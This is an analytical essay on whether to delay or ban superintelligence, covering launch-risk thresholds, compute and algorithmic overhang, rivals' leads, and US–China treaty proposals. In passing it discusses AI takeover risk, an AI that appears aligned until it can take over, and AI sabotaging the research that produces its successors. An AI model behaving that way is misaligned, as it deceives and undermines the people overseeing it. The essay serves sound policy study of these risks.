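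The 97% threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would extend the average remaining life to 1,400 years. In Bostrom's calculations, the threshold rises to 98.6% if life after launch is also twice as good, but falls to 33% if superintelligence extends the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60. Discounting future years also lowers it.

The 1,400-year figure is also doubtful if alignment is unsolvable, because an AI that nobody can align might spare people without curing ageing. Suppose everyone who survived the launch had a one in ten chance of living 1,400 years on average, and otherwise lived the usual 40. A successful launch would then be worth 176 life-years, and the threshold would fall to 77%. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible should probably use a threshold well below 97%.

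Under the impersonal standard, waiting does little harm. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year and a launch risk fixed at 50%, a 25-year delay lowers the chance that civilisation survives and the launch succeeds from 50% to 48.8%. Whether to launch at all depends on how good the future could be without superintelligence. If it would be worth half as much as the future after a successful launch, never launching is better when the risk exceeds 50%. If it would be worth a hundredth as much, the risk must exceed 99%. Concern for future generations therefore supports a permanent ban only for those who think people could have a long and good future without superintelligence.

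### If catastrophe is certain

If launching is certain to kill everyone, delay is valuable even if nobody does any safety research during it, as the last column of the table shows. The aim is then a permanent ban, and a shorter delay is a partial success.

The timing of the catastrophe matters a great deal. Landry and Ellen predict eventual extinction but give no date. If a launch went well at first, ageing was cured, and the machines' drift killed everyone 200 years later, people alive today could expect about 186 more years of life, compared with 40 under a permanent ban. By the existing-people standard, launching would be better if extinction came more than about 41 years after launch.

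The impersonal standard gives the opposite answer in this example. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a civilisation without superintelligence would last 1,000 years on average, so 200 years with superintelligence would be far worse unless those years were extraordinarily good. Someone persuaded by Landry and Ellen could therefore want a permanent ban for the sake of future generations, even though people alive today would be better off without one.

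### What a permanent ban requires and what could replace superintelligence

Some people who call for an indefinite ban don't believe that alignment is impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, but as Bostrom points out, they seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. They would want the ban lifted once someone had completed their alternative route, but if no route exists, the ban should stay in place permanently.

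A permanent ban has to bind everyone who might be able to build superintelligence, including people not yet born. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that even a proven safe AI would not solve this problem, because someone could remove its protections, or independently develop an AI without any, and release copies that nobody could recall. The argument is sound, but it concerns access to the technology and leaves open whether a safe system can exist.

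Officials would also have to tell which systems the ban covers. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that, by Rice's theorem, no program can determine whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent. A ban could work without such a test if it used cruder limits, such as the caps on training and model size that PauseAI favours. Such a ban would forbid some harmless systems, just as a cautious harm checker would reject some harmless programs.

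Governments would have to keep believing that the danger was real. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, thinks that if alignment were found to be impossible, it would be easier to agree not to build dangerous AI, since nobody wants an unaligned one. That is plausible if the finding shows that launching such an AI would be disastrous. A proof that perfect safety is unattainable wouldn't persuade many people, because they already accept technologies that aren't perfectly safe.

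A ban would be easier to keep if people could get much of what they want from superintelligence in other ways. Narrow AI is the obvious substitute, because its behaviour can be simple enough to verify. Yampolskiy gives the extreme example of a program that plays noughts and crosses, which people can understand and control completely. He also thinks people could trade some capability for some control, and that the resulting systems could still be very beneficial, with limited risk.

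Limits on autonomy might reduce risk as much as limits on capability. Melo and colleagues cite an argument that the more control users hand over to an AI, the greater the risk. A tool that designs a drug and then stops for human approval is easier to supervise than an agent that also runs the laboratory and decides what to make next. Landry and Ellen's argument applies to machines that can sustain themselves, so it would not cover AI that depended on people for its chips, power and repairs. Keeping AI dependent in this way is another possible limit. Such limits have to apply to whole systems, because a developer could build a prohibited agent by connecting several permitted tools in a loop.

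Good substitutes would also strengthen the case for never launching. If narrow AI raised average remaining life from 40 years to 200, the risk above which a permanent ban is better for people now alive would fall from 97% to about 86%. At a 50% risk, narrow AI would have to raise average remaining life to 700 years for never launching to be as good for them as launching. Substitutes would also have to help with dangers other than ageing, because Bostrom expects technologies other than AI to pose a growing risk to civilisation.

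### If a ban is bound to fail

If catastrophe is certain, a ban meant to be permanent is better than launching now, even if it eventually fails and so only delays the launch. A ban with a 5% chance of failing each year would give people now alive about 13 more years of life on average, and one with a 1% chance would give them about 29, whereas launching now would give them none.

The same reasoning holds whenever the risk is above the threshold. A ban that eventually fails has a value between V and 40, so if never launching is better than launching now, a ban of any length is also better than launching now.

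This assumes that the eventual launch would be no more dangerous than a launch today. It might be more dangerous if a secret project broke the ban and took no precautions. Suppose a launch today has a 98% risk of killing everyone, so that launching gives 28 life-years, but a launch that broke the ban would certainly kill everyone. The ban would then have to last about 48 years to be better than launching now.

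The objection is more damaging under the impersonal standard, because a ban that eventually fails does not protect later generations. If the chance of failure stays at 1% a year, the ban has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. But failure isn't inevitable if the yearly chance shrinks fast enough. If it starts at 1% and falls by a fiftieth each year, the yearly chances add up to a finite total, and the ban has about a 60% chance of never failing.

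A ban could become more secure in this way if inspections improved, if fewer people knew how to build frontier systems, or if substitutes removed most of the temptation to build them. Those changes would have to outweigh the falling cost of computing, which makes a ban harder to enforce each year.

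## Compute and algorithms that accumulate during a delay

The falling cost of computing complicates temporary delays as well as permanent bans. If developers stop training stronger models while chips and methods keep improving, they can train a much stronger model as soon as the delay ends. An *overhang* is the compute or algorithms that build up in this way, and it has two parts:

- The *compute overhang* is the compute that developers could put into a training run on the day a limit ends, divided by the compute in the largest run the limit allowed.
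- The *algorithmic overhang* is the factor by which methods not yet used in a frontier model reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

Multiplying the growth in compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency gives the possible jump in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for how efficiently developers use it. With six times the compute and methods that need a third as much, developers can train as if they had 18 times the compute.

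The worry about overhang depends on a chain of events:

1. A limit stops frontier training, but chipmakers and researchers carry on.
2. The limit ends all at once.
3. Developers quickly use everything that has accumulated, so capability rises in months by as much as it would otherwise have risen in years.
4. Safety researchers and institutions have less time to learn from each level of capability before the next one arrives.

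AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses the term in an older sense, for a situation where enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems when someone first writes the software. Both kinds of overhang could occur together. Chips that serve customers during a pause could later train a stronger model and then run many copies of it.

### The dispute of 2023

Nora Belrose, then a researcher at EleutherAI, argued against a pause in a well-known September 2023 essay, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Belrose argued that a pause would limit alignment researchers to testing their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, and that some capability research would move underground or abroad. Belrose also argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so capability could leap when it ended.

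Belrose thought alignment research was going fairly well because researchers could try their methods on real models and learn from the results. The argument therefore depends on something like case A, in which work on present methods lowers the risk. Someone who believes case B expects to learn little about superintelligence from those experiments, and so sees less harm in interrupting them.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written a month before Belrose's essay but published later, addresses the same worry. It grants, for the sake of argument, that researchers learn most from the strongest models. But it predicts that a pause would reduce investment in chips, research spending and the number of people entering the field. It also argues that much of the remaining work has to happen in sequence, so developers could not catch up immediately. Because the extra time is the direct effect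 of a pause and overhang is a side effect, the essay calls for good evidence before concluding that the side effect is larger.

One reader answered that if chips become four times as fast each year, three years give 64 times the compute for the same money. Equal progress in algorithms raises this to 4,096, and doubling the budget every year raises it to about 32,000. This estimate is too high, mainly because the reader's example was Nvidia's gaming cards, which come out about every two years. Measured growth rates give a factor of about 420 over three years.

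### How large the jump could be

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the performance of leading AI computing clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. The number of chips in a cluster and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold. For algorithms, a common estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. If both trends continued through a two-year pause, effective compute would grow by a factor of

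2.5² × 3² ≈ 56

In raw training compute, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was probably about this large.

The result is an upper bound for these two rates, because it assumes that a pause slows neither and that developers can use the whole gain at once. The largest training runs have grown faster than clusters, at about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But some of that growth probably came from running clusters for longer, and developers could only start these longer runs after the pause ended.

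The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain than the growth of clusters. The threefold figure comes largely from a 2024 study, led by Anson Ho, of 231 language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute requirement halved every 8.4 months, or fell about 2.7-fold a year, with a 95% interval equivalent to 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates between about 2.8-fold and fourfold.

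*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined many AI tests into one scale and found faster progress, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts at about sixfold a year. Ho's own best guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Unlike most estimates, this includes training after pretraining. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for only about 2.1-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found 16-fold to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025.

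| Source of the estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Effective compute after a two-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithmic progress | none | 6 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 28 times |
| Common estimate | 3-fold | 56 times |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 225 times |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 625 times |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1,600 to 22,500 times |

The last row measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls. One way to reduce that compute is to train a smaller model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI gives an example in which the smaller model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. During a pause, there would be no model stronger than the frontier to copy, so this method would help other developers reach the frontier but wouldn't advance it. MIRI's figures are therefore a better guide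 to how fast a ban becomes difficult to enforce than to how far capability would jump after a pause.

### Whether companies would keep buying better chips

Clusters have grown so quickly partly because companies increased spending on the leading ones about 1.9-fold each year. A company that is not allowed to train a larger model has less reason to keep increasing its spending. If chips kept improving 1.6-fold a year but the number of chips in a cluster stayed the same, the two-year jump would be 23-fold instead of 56-fold.

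Chips might also improve more slowly during a delay. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* points out that AI is a major market for graphics processors and the only market for Google's TPUs, so restricting AI would weaken the incentive to develop better ones. Some readers of the 2023 essay replied that companies would still need chips to run existing models, and that the chip industry had already grown large by selling chips for video games before they were needed for AI.

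Which of the two effects is stronger probably depends on how long the pause lasts. During a two-year pause, most of the factories and data centres already under construction would open anyway. Over a decade, investment would depend on how much companies could earn from the models they were still allowed to run.

### Whether algorithms would keep improving without frontier experiments

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only the compute used to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, or with only eight Nvidia H100 chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from experiments on one machine with eight older chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely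 to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

These counts leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. The compute used for such innovations has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continues, half of them will need the equivalent of at least 1,000 H100s by 2028, so limits on compute may slow research more in the future than they would have in the past.

An idea from a small experiment may be useful only in a large model. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained small language models with and without several innovations. Some improved efficiency at every size tested, by up to 3.5 times when combined. Others made the smallest models worse and caught up with the baseline only as the models grew. A member of the same team reports in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances needed a great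 deal of compute to develop and validate.

Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared transformers with LSTMs, an earlier design. A transformer needed about eight times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. When they extrapolated to the large training runs of 2023, two changes that matter more at larger scale accounted for 88% of the efficiency gain since 2012, measured on a logarithmic scale. Changes that help equally at every scale improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold in 11 years, or 9% a year.

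If only improvements of that second kind accumulated during a pause, the two-year jump would be about sevenfold, almost all of it from chips. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also attributes frontier progress mainly to compute, which grew almost 5,000-fold, while shared algorithmic improvements contributed a factor of 7.5.

Sevenfold is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a very long way from experiments on models with fewer than 30 million parameters. They also left out most improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Companies could keep improving their data throughout a pause. Researchers might also invent something as important as the transformer during the pause without being able to tell how useful it would be at scale. They would need time to find it among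 their other ideas once the limit ended, but the resulting jump could be larger than anyone expected.

### Whether a jump is worse than steady growth

The overhang of chips and algorithms that builds up during a pause does not by itself make AI more capable than it would have been without the pause. If chips and algorithms keep improving at full speed, developers return to the old trend after the pause, and if either slows down, they end up below it. They could overshoot the trend only if the pause increased investment, for example because governments stockpiled chips before it began.

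Compute and algorithms that accumulate during a pause let developers pass through the most dangerous levels of AI faster once it ends. Suppose dangerous AI is one year of normal progress away when a government imposes a two-year pause. Afterwards, developers catch up with the old trend in six months, which means making two and a half years of progress at five times the normal speed. They reach the dangerous level 2.2 years from now instead of one, so the pause still delays it by 1.2 years, but the last year of progress before it takes only about 2.4 months.

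If the dangerous level is five years away, the same pause gains no time, and safety researchers spend two years without access to better models. Developers are back on the old trend after two and a half years and reach the dangerous level on the original date. A full overhang is therefore a much stronger objection to a pause long before AI becomes dangerous than to one shortly before.

In the one-year example, the pause gives safety researchers 24 months with today's models and 2.4 months with stronger ones, instead of 12 months with stronger ones. The pause reduces what they learn only if a month with the stronger models is worth more than two and a half months with today's. In Gan's scenarios, research productivity at most triples by the end of takeoff, so the average increase over the final year would probably be smaller. Bostrom assumes a much bigger increase, but only once AGI exists,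 when developers could pause again.

In Gan's model, going faster doesn't change the total step risk, so a rapid catch-up adds no danger of its own. The worry about overhang depends on each step being more dangerous when developers take it quickly. If the monthly step risk rose with the square of the speed, for example, catching up at five times the normal speed would multiply the total step risk by five.

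Nobody has measured how the danger depends on speed. Bostrom lists overhang among the ways a pause could backfire, and worries that people would have had no chance to learn from living with weaker AI systems. This concern seems most convincing for misuse and accidents, which people can often learn to handle after small incidents. If the main danger is that an AI appears aligned until it can take over, people may learn little from a series of harmless weaker systems.

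### Whether it has happened with other technologies

In December 2023, AI Impacts published a search for similar jumps in the history of technology. The researcher looked through 135 database entries on the cost and production of technologies and 21 case studies of technological progress, which together provided several hundred graphs. A good example would show steady progress, a pause with an outside cause, and then rapid growth back to the old trend because some important input had kept improving during the pause.

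None of the graphs fitted well. The closest was the land speed record, which stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and after someone put one in a car in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it did not quite return to the earlier trend. Progress in fibre-optic cables also paused and then caught up, but the pause came from a technical difficulty, not an outside restriction.

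Prohibition doesn't seem to have produced an overhang, although industrial methods improved while the United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. In the discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, the researcher later reported that US naval tonnage between the world wars seemed to show an overhang, and perhaps Italian tonnage, but that no other great power's did. Navies are a doubtful comparison, because governments build warships quickly when they expect a war.

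AI Impacts suggests that jumps may be rare because governments seldom remove restrictions completely. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines a year later. The rules are still stricter than before the moratorium. Investors and skilled workers may also leave a field during a ban. Investors might come back quickly, but skilled workers would take longer.

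The search is good evidence that pauses don't normally cause an overhang, but few of the cases closely resemble AI. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which stops during a ban, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper. Hardly any other technology has had an input that improved 2.5-fold a year.

### How the design of a delay changes the overhang

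Whether compute, algorithms or both accumulate during a delay depends on what the rule limits. Suppose a government caps the number of operations in a training run, as PauseAI proposes, and keeps the cap fixed. Developers can still use better algorithms below it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a model trained at the cap after two years would be as capable as one that had needed nine times the compute at the start. Capability would rise during the pause, and only unused compute would be left as an overhang at the end. To hold capability constant, the government would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level over those two years, and the unused algorithmic progress would then add to the overhang.

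Limiting chips instead would reduce the compute overhang directly. If clusters stopped improving, the two-year jump would fall from 56-fold to ninefold. One reader of the 2023 essay preferred this approach because a company can't quickly make up for a large chip factory that opens five years late. Limiting chips would probably meet more opposition, however, because existing models run on the same chips and their use would also be restricted.

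Algorithms are harder to limit than compute. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) concludes that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Officials could keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly, which may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier. This monitoring would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves. Barnett also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments might be able to recover chips that had spread too widely, though with difficulty.

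A government could also lift the limit gradually. If it let effective compute grow at the example's old rate of 7.5-fold a year after the two-year pause, developers would stay two years behind the old trend without a jump. But the limit would have to stay in force, because developers could still exceed it 56-fold whenever it ended. If the government instead allowed 56-fold growth a year, developers would rejoin the old trend after two years, moving at twice the normal speed rather than five times.

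Lifting a short pause gradually turns it into several years of regulation, which is politically harder but removes most of the danger of a sudden jump. It would also let developers use part of the accumulated compute for safety, as in Gan's policy of learning first. This assumes that nobody else gets ahead in the meantime.

### How the belief about alignment changes the problem

In case A, overhang makes a delay less valuable but rarely worthless. Suppose developers would otherwise launch in a year, when the risk is 45%. A two-year pause without overhang postpones launch to year three and lowers the risk to 36%. With a full overhang and a six-month catch-up, developers launch after 2.2 years, when the risk is 40%. Overhang therefore removes more than a third of the safety gain. It would remove more if the rapid catch-up were dangerous in itself, and all of it if the original launch date were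 far enough away for developers to catch up fully by then.

Case B needs a 25-year pause, and recent growth rates cannot last that long. If the leading cluster's power needs kept doubling every year, it would eventually use thousands of times as much electricity as the world now generates. But much slower progress would still be a problem. If AI chips improved 1.38-fold a year, one of the rates Pilz and colleagues cite for AI chips in general, and algorithms improved by only 9% a year, the two together would improve about 27,000-fold in 25 years. A training run that now needs 100,000 chips would then need about four.

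In case B, overhang can therefore end the pause before the alternative route is ready, when a launch would still carry a 95% risk. A pause this long has to limit chip production and algorithm research as well as large training runs. Genetic enhancement could continue under those limits, but a Scientist AI would need an exemption for new algorithms, and brain emulation would need one for powerful computers.

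In case C, overhang doesn't affect the decision if the risk is moderate, because people now alive do best by launching at once. If catastrophe is nearly certain, the ban should never end, so the jump that would follow its end matters less than the falling amount of compute needed to violate it. Suppose inspectors now have to find every cluster of 10,000 or more chips. If algorithms improve threefold a year, inspectors will have to find clusters of about 40 chips after five years, and within ten years a single chip will be enough to violate the ban. Barnett writes that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible if, for example, someone could train a dangerous model on one consumer graphics card. If algorithms improved only 9% a year, inspectors would still be looking for clusters of about 4,200 chips after ten years. A permanent ban therefore depends on slowing research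 into algorithms at least as much as on finding chips.

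## Delay and the spread of AI to less careful developers

Cheaper computing also helps developers who never agreed to a delay. If only the most careful companies or countries stop, their rivals may overtake them and launch superintelligence with fewer precautions, in which case the delay would have made the launch more dangerous. The strength of this objection depends on how likely rivals are to overtake and how much more dangerous their launch would be.

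### When to risk losing the lead

Suppose the leading developer could launch now with risk p_now, or wait and launch later with a lower risk, p_later. While it waits, there is a chance q that a rival launches first, with risk p_rival. The overall risk of waiting is

(1 − q) × p_later + q × p_rival

Waiting is safer than launching now when this is below p_now, which means that

q < (p_now − p_later)/(p_rival − p_later)

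Suppose launching now has a 40% risk, waiting would lower it to 20%, and a rival's launch would have a 60% risk. Waiting is safer if the rival has less than a 50% chance of launching first. If waiting would lower the risk only to 35%, it is safer only if the rival's chance of launching first is below 20%.

Waiting can backfire only if the rival is more dangerous than the leader would be if it launched today, not just more dangerous than the leader would be after waiting. If the rival's risk were also 40%, waiting would be no more dangerous than launching now, even if the rival were certain to win.

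The formula assumes that a successful launch by the leader prevents anyone else from launching a dangerous system. If it doesn't, launching first achieves less, because a rival may still launch one. Rivals might also sabotage the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence, modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which states sabotage any country's bid for dominance through AI. A leader then couldn't count on launching first, however fast it went. But it could also sabotage a rival that was about to overtake it, which would make waiting safer.

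### How long the lead is

Estimates of a lead generally measure how long the follower takes to match something the leader has already done. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the US lead over China at about four to eight months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses around seven months. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about four months in 2026. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which individual developer is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

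A follower might slow down if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms discovered in the US. If the US lead is now six months, that implies China would advance at about half its present speed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect a US pause to gain only about six months. They think an agreement between the US and China alone would last a couple of years before another country caught up.

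These figures describe how long it takes to reach today's frontier, which may be some way from superintelligence. They still give a rough idea of how long a delay can last before a developer not taking part in it takes the lead. The table shows the effect of waiting for these lengths of time, and for much longer, in case A, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. The last two columns show how high the chance of a rival launching first can be before waiting stops being safer.

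| Length of wait | Risk after waiting | If the rival's risk is 60% | If the rival's risk is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 47% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 year | 45% | 33% | 11% |
| 2 years | 40.5% | 49% | 19% |
| 10 years | 17% | 77% | 45% |

A US pause of six months to a year therefore adds little safety in case A, and a modest chance of losing the lead to a very careless rival would cancel that gain. The lead is more valuable if research reduces risk faster. At the rate Gan fitted, a year of research lowers the risk to about 22%, and waiting is safer even if there is a 74% chance that a rival whose launch carries a 60% risk will launch first.

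A leader can decide during a pause when to end it. The AI Futures Project argues that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, which would keep q low. This works only if American officials can tell how far China has got, and they could be wrong if China has a secret project. A leader that uses up its lead early also won't have it later, when the systems are more dangerous.

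However, the lead may be worth less than it appears if rivals can steal the models. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from able to protect their models against a foreign state, so China might obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If companies used a pause to improve their security, the US could have a larger lead at the most dangerous stage.

### Who imposes the pause

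Bostrom compares pauses by a single company, by a government and by international agreement. A company that is ahead can use some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. Bostrom considers this relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the competitor also agrees to stop. At present, it would probably last a few months at most.

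A government moratorium can last longer because it binds every company in the country. But if the government exempts national security, AI development may move from civilian companies to the military. Bostrom thinks this could lead to more emphasis on destructive uses, less openness and perhaps less competent alignment work. The shift could also help those in power stage a coup. A moratorium might also last too long, particularly if it results from a political movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence. Regulators could instead allow any system that meets a safety standard, but Bostrom doubts that they could write sensible standards precisely enough.

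An international prohibition can last longest, and the AI Futures Project estimates that it could hold for years and potentially decades. It avoids some of the dangers of a national exemption if inspectors can check military projects as well. But Bostrom worries that the enforcement system could eventually produce a global totalitarian state, and that a tightly enforced ban could become permanent because there would be nowhere left to develop AI. With weaker enforcement, development would continue in the least cooperative countries or in secret programmes run by countries that had signed. Governments might also clash over accusations of cheating.

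If the US and China were equally advanced just before dangerous systems arrived, neither would have a lead it could use up by delaying. Bostrom suggests that they could both suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. This would require much less control than a global ban, but other countries would still be catching up.

The right to withdraw from an agreement matters for the same reason. Finke found that arms-control and environmental treaties mostly specify how a country can leave, not what would end the whole treaty. He recommends four months' notice for leaving an AI treaty, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outsider obtained enough chips to match the members, the members could then resume training in time to stay ahead. But a short notice period makes it easier to abandon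 the agreement.

### What the main proposals assume about rivals

The AI Futures Project's domestic proposals assume that the US can slow down without losing its lead, at least for about a year. Besides the pause, compute quotas and risk cap covered earlier, one option is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. Companies would have to wait nine months after training a new model before using it in their research. The group expects this to delay when AI could sabotage the research that produces its successors.

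The government could tighten the risk cap if China adopted similar rules and relax it if China accelerated. The cap would therefore reflect how safe the US could be while staying ahead, which may be much less safe than anyone would like. In the group's example, the chance of an AI takeover would still be around 40%.

An agreement with China could achieve more. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a scenario, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. The plan relies on verification and mutual vulnerability instead of trust. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the US would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need encrypted messages from China to keep running.

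A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could sign an agreement and continue in secret, since it would gain from slowing the US whatever happened. That is a real incentive to cheat, but the agreement could still reduce risk. In case A, a ten-year agreement is safer than launching now unless a rival with a 60% risk has more than a 77% chance of launching first. To launch first, a secret project would have to hide its chips and researchers for years and still make enough progress.

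How much AI an agreement allows also affects the reward for cheating. Under Plan A, countries keep using a great deal of AI, so a small secret project may give a country little advantage. The same project would be worth more if everyone else had dismantled their chips. An online commenter on the AI Futures Project's plan argued that if both governments knew of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, either could use it in secret. To hold back, each would have to believe that launching was too dangerous even if the other might launch first.

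If the agreement collapsed, the compute overhang could also lead to very rapid progress. Forethought thinks this would make things only slightly worse if catastrophe was almost certain anyway, but much worse if the risk would otherwise have been about 10% and progress slower.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI is stricter. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The treaty would also restrict research into more capable AI because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains, progress would otherwise continue through better data and algorithms.

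Scher and colleagues assume that rival governments will suspect each other of cheating by hiding chips, so inspectors would have to find existing chips as well as track new ones, and the US and China could carry out their own checks. If a country refused to join, members would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If members found someone building superintelligence anyway, they could impose sanctions and, if necessary, disrupt the project by other means. Scher and colleagues expect that a sufficiently worried coalition led by the US and China could bring in other potential developers or stop them.

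This amount of monitoring could help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that but think the present course is more dangerous, because as few as one to ten people might control an aligned superintelligence. They acknowledge that governments aren't yet willing to sign such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency. Even with a treaty in place, leaders might have to weigh the risk that a secret project would succeed against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. They would then have to repeat the break-even calculation with little reliable information about q.

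Current talks between the US and China are far more modest. In September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said a summit in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, and said they had agreed to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Neither measure limits how fast anyone develops AI. In September, President Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

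The Institute for Progress report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the dialogue to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It also proposes extending the US lead by tightening controls on chips and making American models harder to copy. These controls should make a unilateral slowdown safer, but they may make China less willing to negotiate.

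### Whether rivals are careless and determined to continue

A rival isn't necessarily less careful than a leader in a hurry. It may cut corners to catch up, and if its project is secret, few outsiders could check its work. But it would launch later, and could use safety research that others had published in the meantime. In the example at the start of this section, if published research lowered the rival's risk from 60% to 50%, waiting would be safer as long as the rival had less than a two-thirds chance of launching first. A leader that waits therefore has a reason to share its safety research, even with competitors it doesn't trust.

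Some people who call a rival careless may be more worried about what it would do with an aligned superintelligence. A country might reasonably fear permanent domination by another government. If domination counts as a catastrophe, that fear is a reason to raise p_rival, but only if the rival can control what it builds. If its superintelligence is misaligned, the rival's political intentions, good or bad, make little difference.

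The evidence that China relies on copying supports a short American pause more than a long one. Copying can bring China close to the frontier, but to overtake the United States it would have to make progress of its own. Once it had nothing left to copy, it might advance slowly, or it might put more money and researchers into original work. The estimate that China would take a year to catch up is therefore a weak guide to what would happen after that year.

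Restraint could also change what rivals want to do. The AI Futures Project suggests that China might follow the US because it also wants AI to be safe, and that experience with domestic rules would help set up an international system. Bostrom points out that campaigning for a pause could instead draw attention to the strategic importance of AI and intensify competition. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on the reason the leader gives for stopping. Rivals would have a reason to stop too if a public demonstration showed that a system was dangerous, but they would mainly see a pause that looked like a result of domestic politics as a chance to catch up.

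Even a small chance that a rival will also stop can change whether waiting is the safer choice. Suppose a rival would have a 60% chance of launching first if it continued. With the risks in the opening example, this is above the 50% limit, so waiting would be a mistake. But if there is a 25% chance that the rival stops too, its overall chance of launching first falls to 45%, and waiting becomes safer.

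### When it matters who launches

All of this assumes that care lowers the risk, as it does in case A. In case B, present methods achieve almost nothing, and the alternative route won't be ready for 25 years, which is longer than any unilateral lead. A year's pause would leave the risk at 95%, and losing the lead to even the most careless rival would add at most five percentage points. An international prohibition that lasted 25 years would lower the risk to 10%. Judged by risk at launch alone, it would be worth attempting if the chance of a rival launching first was below about 94%, even if that rival was certain to cause a catastrophe.

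In case C, the risk is the same whoever launches, so only the launch date matters. If the risk is fixed at 50%, people now alive do best if someone launches as soon as possible. With the mortality figures in the running example, their average expected remaining life would fall by about eight years if the leader halted and this postponed the first launch by six months. If catastrophe is certain, the leader should stop even if nobody else does. If the leader would have launched in a year and its closest rival six months later, stopping gives everyone at least six more months to live, and longer if the rival depended on copying the leader.

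## Forgone benefits and whose interests count

Even when no rival exists, a delay harms people by making them wait longer for the benefits of a successful launch. The size of that harm depends on how much of those benefits people could get without superintelligence, and on whether future generations count as well as people now alive.

### What people would go without

The largest loss from delay is probably medical, because Bostrom expects a superintelligence to cure the diseases and ageing behind most of the world's 170,000 deaths a day. It could also protect people from other catastrophes by helping governments avoid wars and countering new biological weapons. Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession and leave people fighting over limited resources.

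New treatments might take years to develop and distribute after advanced AI launches, but that lag wouldn't much reduce the benefits lost by waiting. If cures arrive ten years after launch, postponing launch by a year still postpones the cures by a year.

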